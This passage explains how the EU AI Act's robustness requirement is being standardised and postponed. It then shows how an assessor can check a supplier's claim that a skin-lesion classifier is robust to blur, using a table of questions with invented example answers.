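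The whole programme is late. The first deadline was April 2025, and the Commission replaced the request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, but a Council of the EU presentation gives it as August 2026. The accuracy and robustness standards missed both dates.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a draft that passes its enquiry skip the final vote (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition of a robustness standard could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out, so an assessor should look for those comments as well as reading the text.

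The EU also postponed the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the missing standards as one reason. The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The skin classifier would fall under the later date because it is a medical device.

By October 2026, the Act had only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. Its history suggests how long a robustness standard may take. ETUC reports that the enquiry on EN 18286 ran from late 2025 to January 2026, drew 1,288 comments and ended without enough support. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

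It took a little under a year to get from the start of the enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026 to be of use by December 2027. That looks unlikely, since the project began in August, and August 2028 is more realistic. The draft could move faster if it passes its enquiry at the first attempt, and the committee can presumably reuse much of the joint text.

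If the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any, but might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. In the meantime, a provider can still comply with Article 15, but has to fully justify its tests and thresholds itself.

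Outsiders can't easily follow this work, because the committee's drafts and minutes are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that the Commission allowed private bodies to write rules with legal effect behind closed doors. The European Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), dated 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The public has a stronger right to see a standard once the Commission has cited it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards in the case before it, because they form part of EU law.

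### What certificates and ratings cover

A genuine certificate may cover something other than robustness. EN 18286 applies to the provider's quality management system, such as its procedures for design, testing and documentation. A provider could follow all of these procedures, find that its classifier loses a lot of accuracy under blur, record the result correctly and sell the classifier anyway. The certificate would be good evidence that the test report exists and that somebody reviewed it.

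A CE mark covers the product, and the provider affixes it after a conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself, but a medical device such as a skin classifier needs an outside body. The assessor should check who did the assessment and whether it took place before the high-risk rules applied. A skin classifier with a CE mark from 2026 received it under medical device law, not under Article 15.

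ISO/IEC may eventually offer something closer. ETUC's newsletter mentions a ballot on a proposed standard, numbered 26582, for assessing the functional correctness of AI systems on the basis of ISO/IEC 25059. A certificate under it would cover the classifier's 94% result in ordinary conditions, but its performance on blurred images would need a separate test.

Some countries have voluntary schemes. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has developed a way to rate the robustness of AI systems in telecom networks. A clinic can't use the rating of a program that detects network faults to judge the robustness of one that classifies photographs of moles, even if both come from the same supplier. Singapore's AI Verify is a public testing framework with open-source software that can apply blur and other corruptions to images and measure the effect on a classifier. It sets no pass mark, so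 if a supplier says it has "completed AI Verify", the assessor still needs to read the report.

A rating scale can also hide a weakness by averaging results. For example, a scheme might divide accuracy under each disturbance by ordinary accuracy, average the ratios and award four stars out of five for an average from 0.85 to 0.95. A skin classifier that scores 0.99 for noise, 0.98 for image compression, 0.97 for lamplight and 0.62 for blur would average 0.89 and earn four stars. If its ordinary accuracy is 94%, it is right on only 58% of blurred photographs. An assessor should ask for the score under each condition and treat a supplier's refusal to provide it as a reason to disregard the stars.

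Checklists can also reward activity rather than results. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 15 into checks for assessors. One is whether the provider has tested the system under extreme loads or with unusual cases. Another is whether the provider can detect changes in the incoming data and has examined how the system behaves under them. A third, called chaos engineering, is whether the provider has deliberately caused faults in a realistic environment. These checks cover hardware and software failures, which a list based only on 25059 would miss. But a provider can pass the first check by running a stress test that the system fails badly, unless the assessor also asks for the result.

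### The assessor's questions

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a more demanding list of questions for companies that use language models to select job applicants. For cybersecurity, the list covers which quantitative indicator the provider chose, which threshold on it counts as appropriate, and what limitations the system has. It also covers whether other legal requirements affect robustness, which technical measures maintain robustness over the system's lifecycle, and whether the provider has looked for EU-approved benchmarks and could switch to new ones.

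The table adapts these questions, and the division into "of what" and "to what", to the claim that the skin classifier "is robust to blur". The answers are invented.

| Question | An answer that an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Which system does the claim cover? | Version 5.1, with its number format and a list of supported phones |
| Which performance has to hold? | The share of suspicious moles referred and the share of harmless ones cleared |
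| How much blur, and of what kind? | Blur that spreads a sharp edge over two to six pixels, both computer-made and from unsteady hands |
| Why this range? | Of 8,000 photographs that patients sent in last year, 97% had no more than six pixels of blur |
| What is the threshold, and when did the provider set it? | A minimum for each of the two shares, in a document that predates the test and gives the reasons |
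| What did the test find? | Both shares with and without blur, the number of photographs and the margin of error, for each skin-tone group |
| Where did the photographs come from? | Patients who supplied no training data, with a list of every test the supplier ran |
| What happens beyond six pixels? | The classifier asks for another picture, with figures for how often it fails to do so |
| What did the robustness cost? | The ordinary scores of the previous version, for comparison |
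| What keeps the claim true after the sale? | A repeat test for each new version and phone, and a quarterly check of real photographs |
| Which text does the supplier rely on? | Articles 9 and 15 directly, as no harmonised standard covers robustness |

The bare claim half-answers one of the eleven questions, because it specifies the disturbance but not its strength. The assessor can stop there, without running a test, and should find that the supplier hasn't demonstrated robustness to blur. A finding that the classifier isn't robust would need separate evidence, such as a test in which it clearly misses its threshold.

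Suppose the supplier then sends the report on its 2,000 blurred photographs, in which accuracy fell by 3.5 points against a limit of 4. The report contains answers to several questions, but the margin of error extends past the limit, there is only one figure for all moles, and the supplier blurred the photographs by computer.

Some gaps matter more than others. For a classifier that decides who sees a doctor, the missing figure for suspicious moles is serious enough to withhold approval, because the whole loss in performance could come from those moles. The use of computer-made blur is a smaller problem that a few hundred real photographs might resolve. A missing record of the previous version's scores would rarely justify rejecting the product, as long as the current version's ordinary scores are high enough.

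Asking the questions in this order also saves money, because the first five need only documents, and a supplier who can't answer them has no claim to test. If the threshold is dated later than the results, the assessor should ask for a new test on new photographs, because the supplier could have chosen the threshold to make the old results pass.

The assessor can also replace the word "robust" with a narrower claim for the supplier to sign: "On 2,000 photographs that we blurred by computer, to at most six pixels, version 5.1 was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% on the sharp originals." A clinic can compare these figures with the minimum accuracy it requires, and a regulator can compare the claim with the instructions for use, which should warn patients to hold the phone still.
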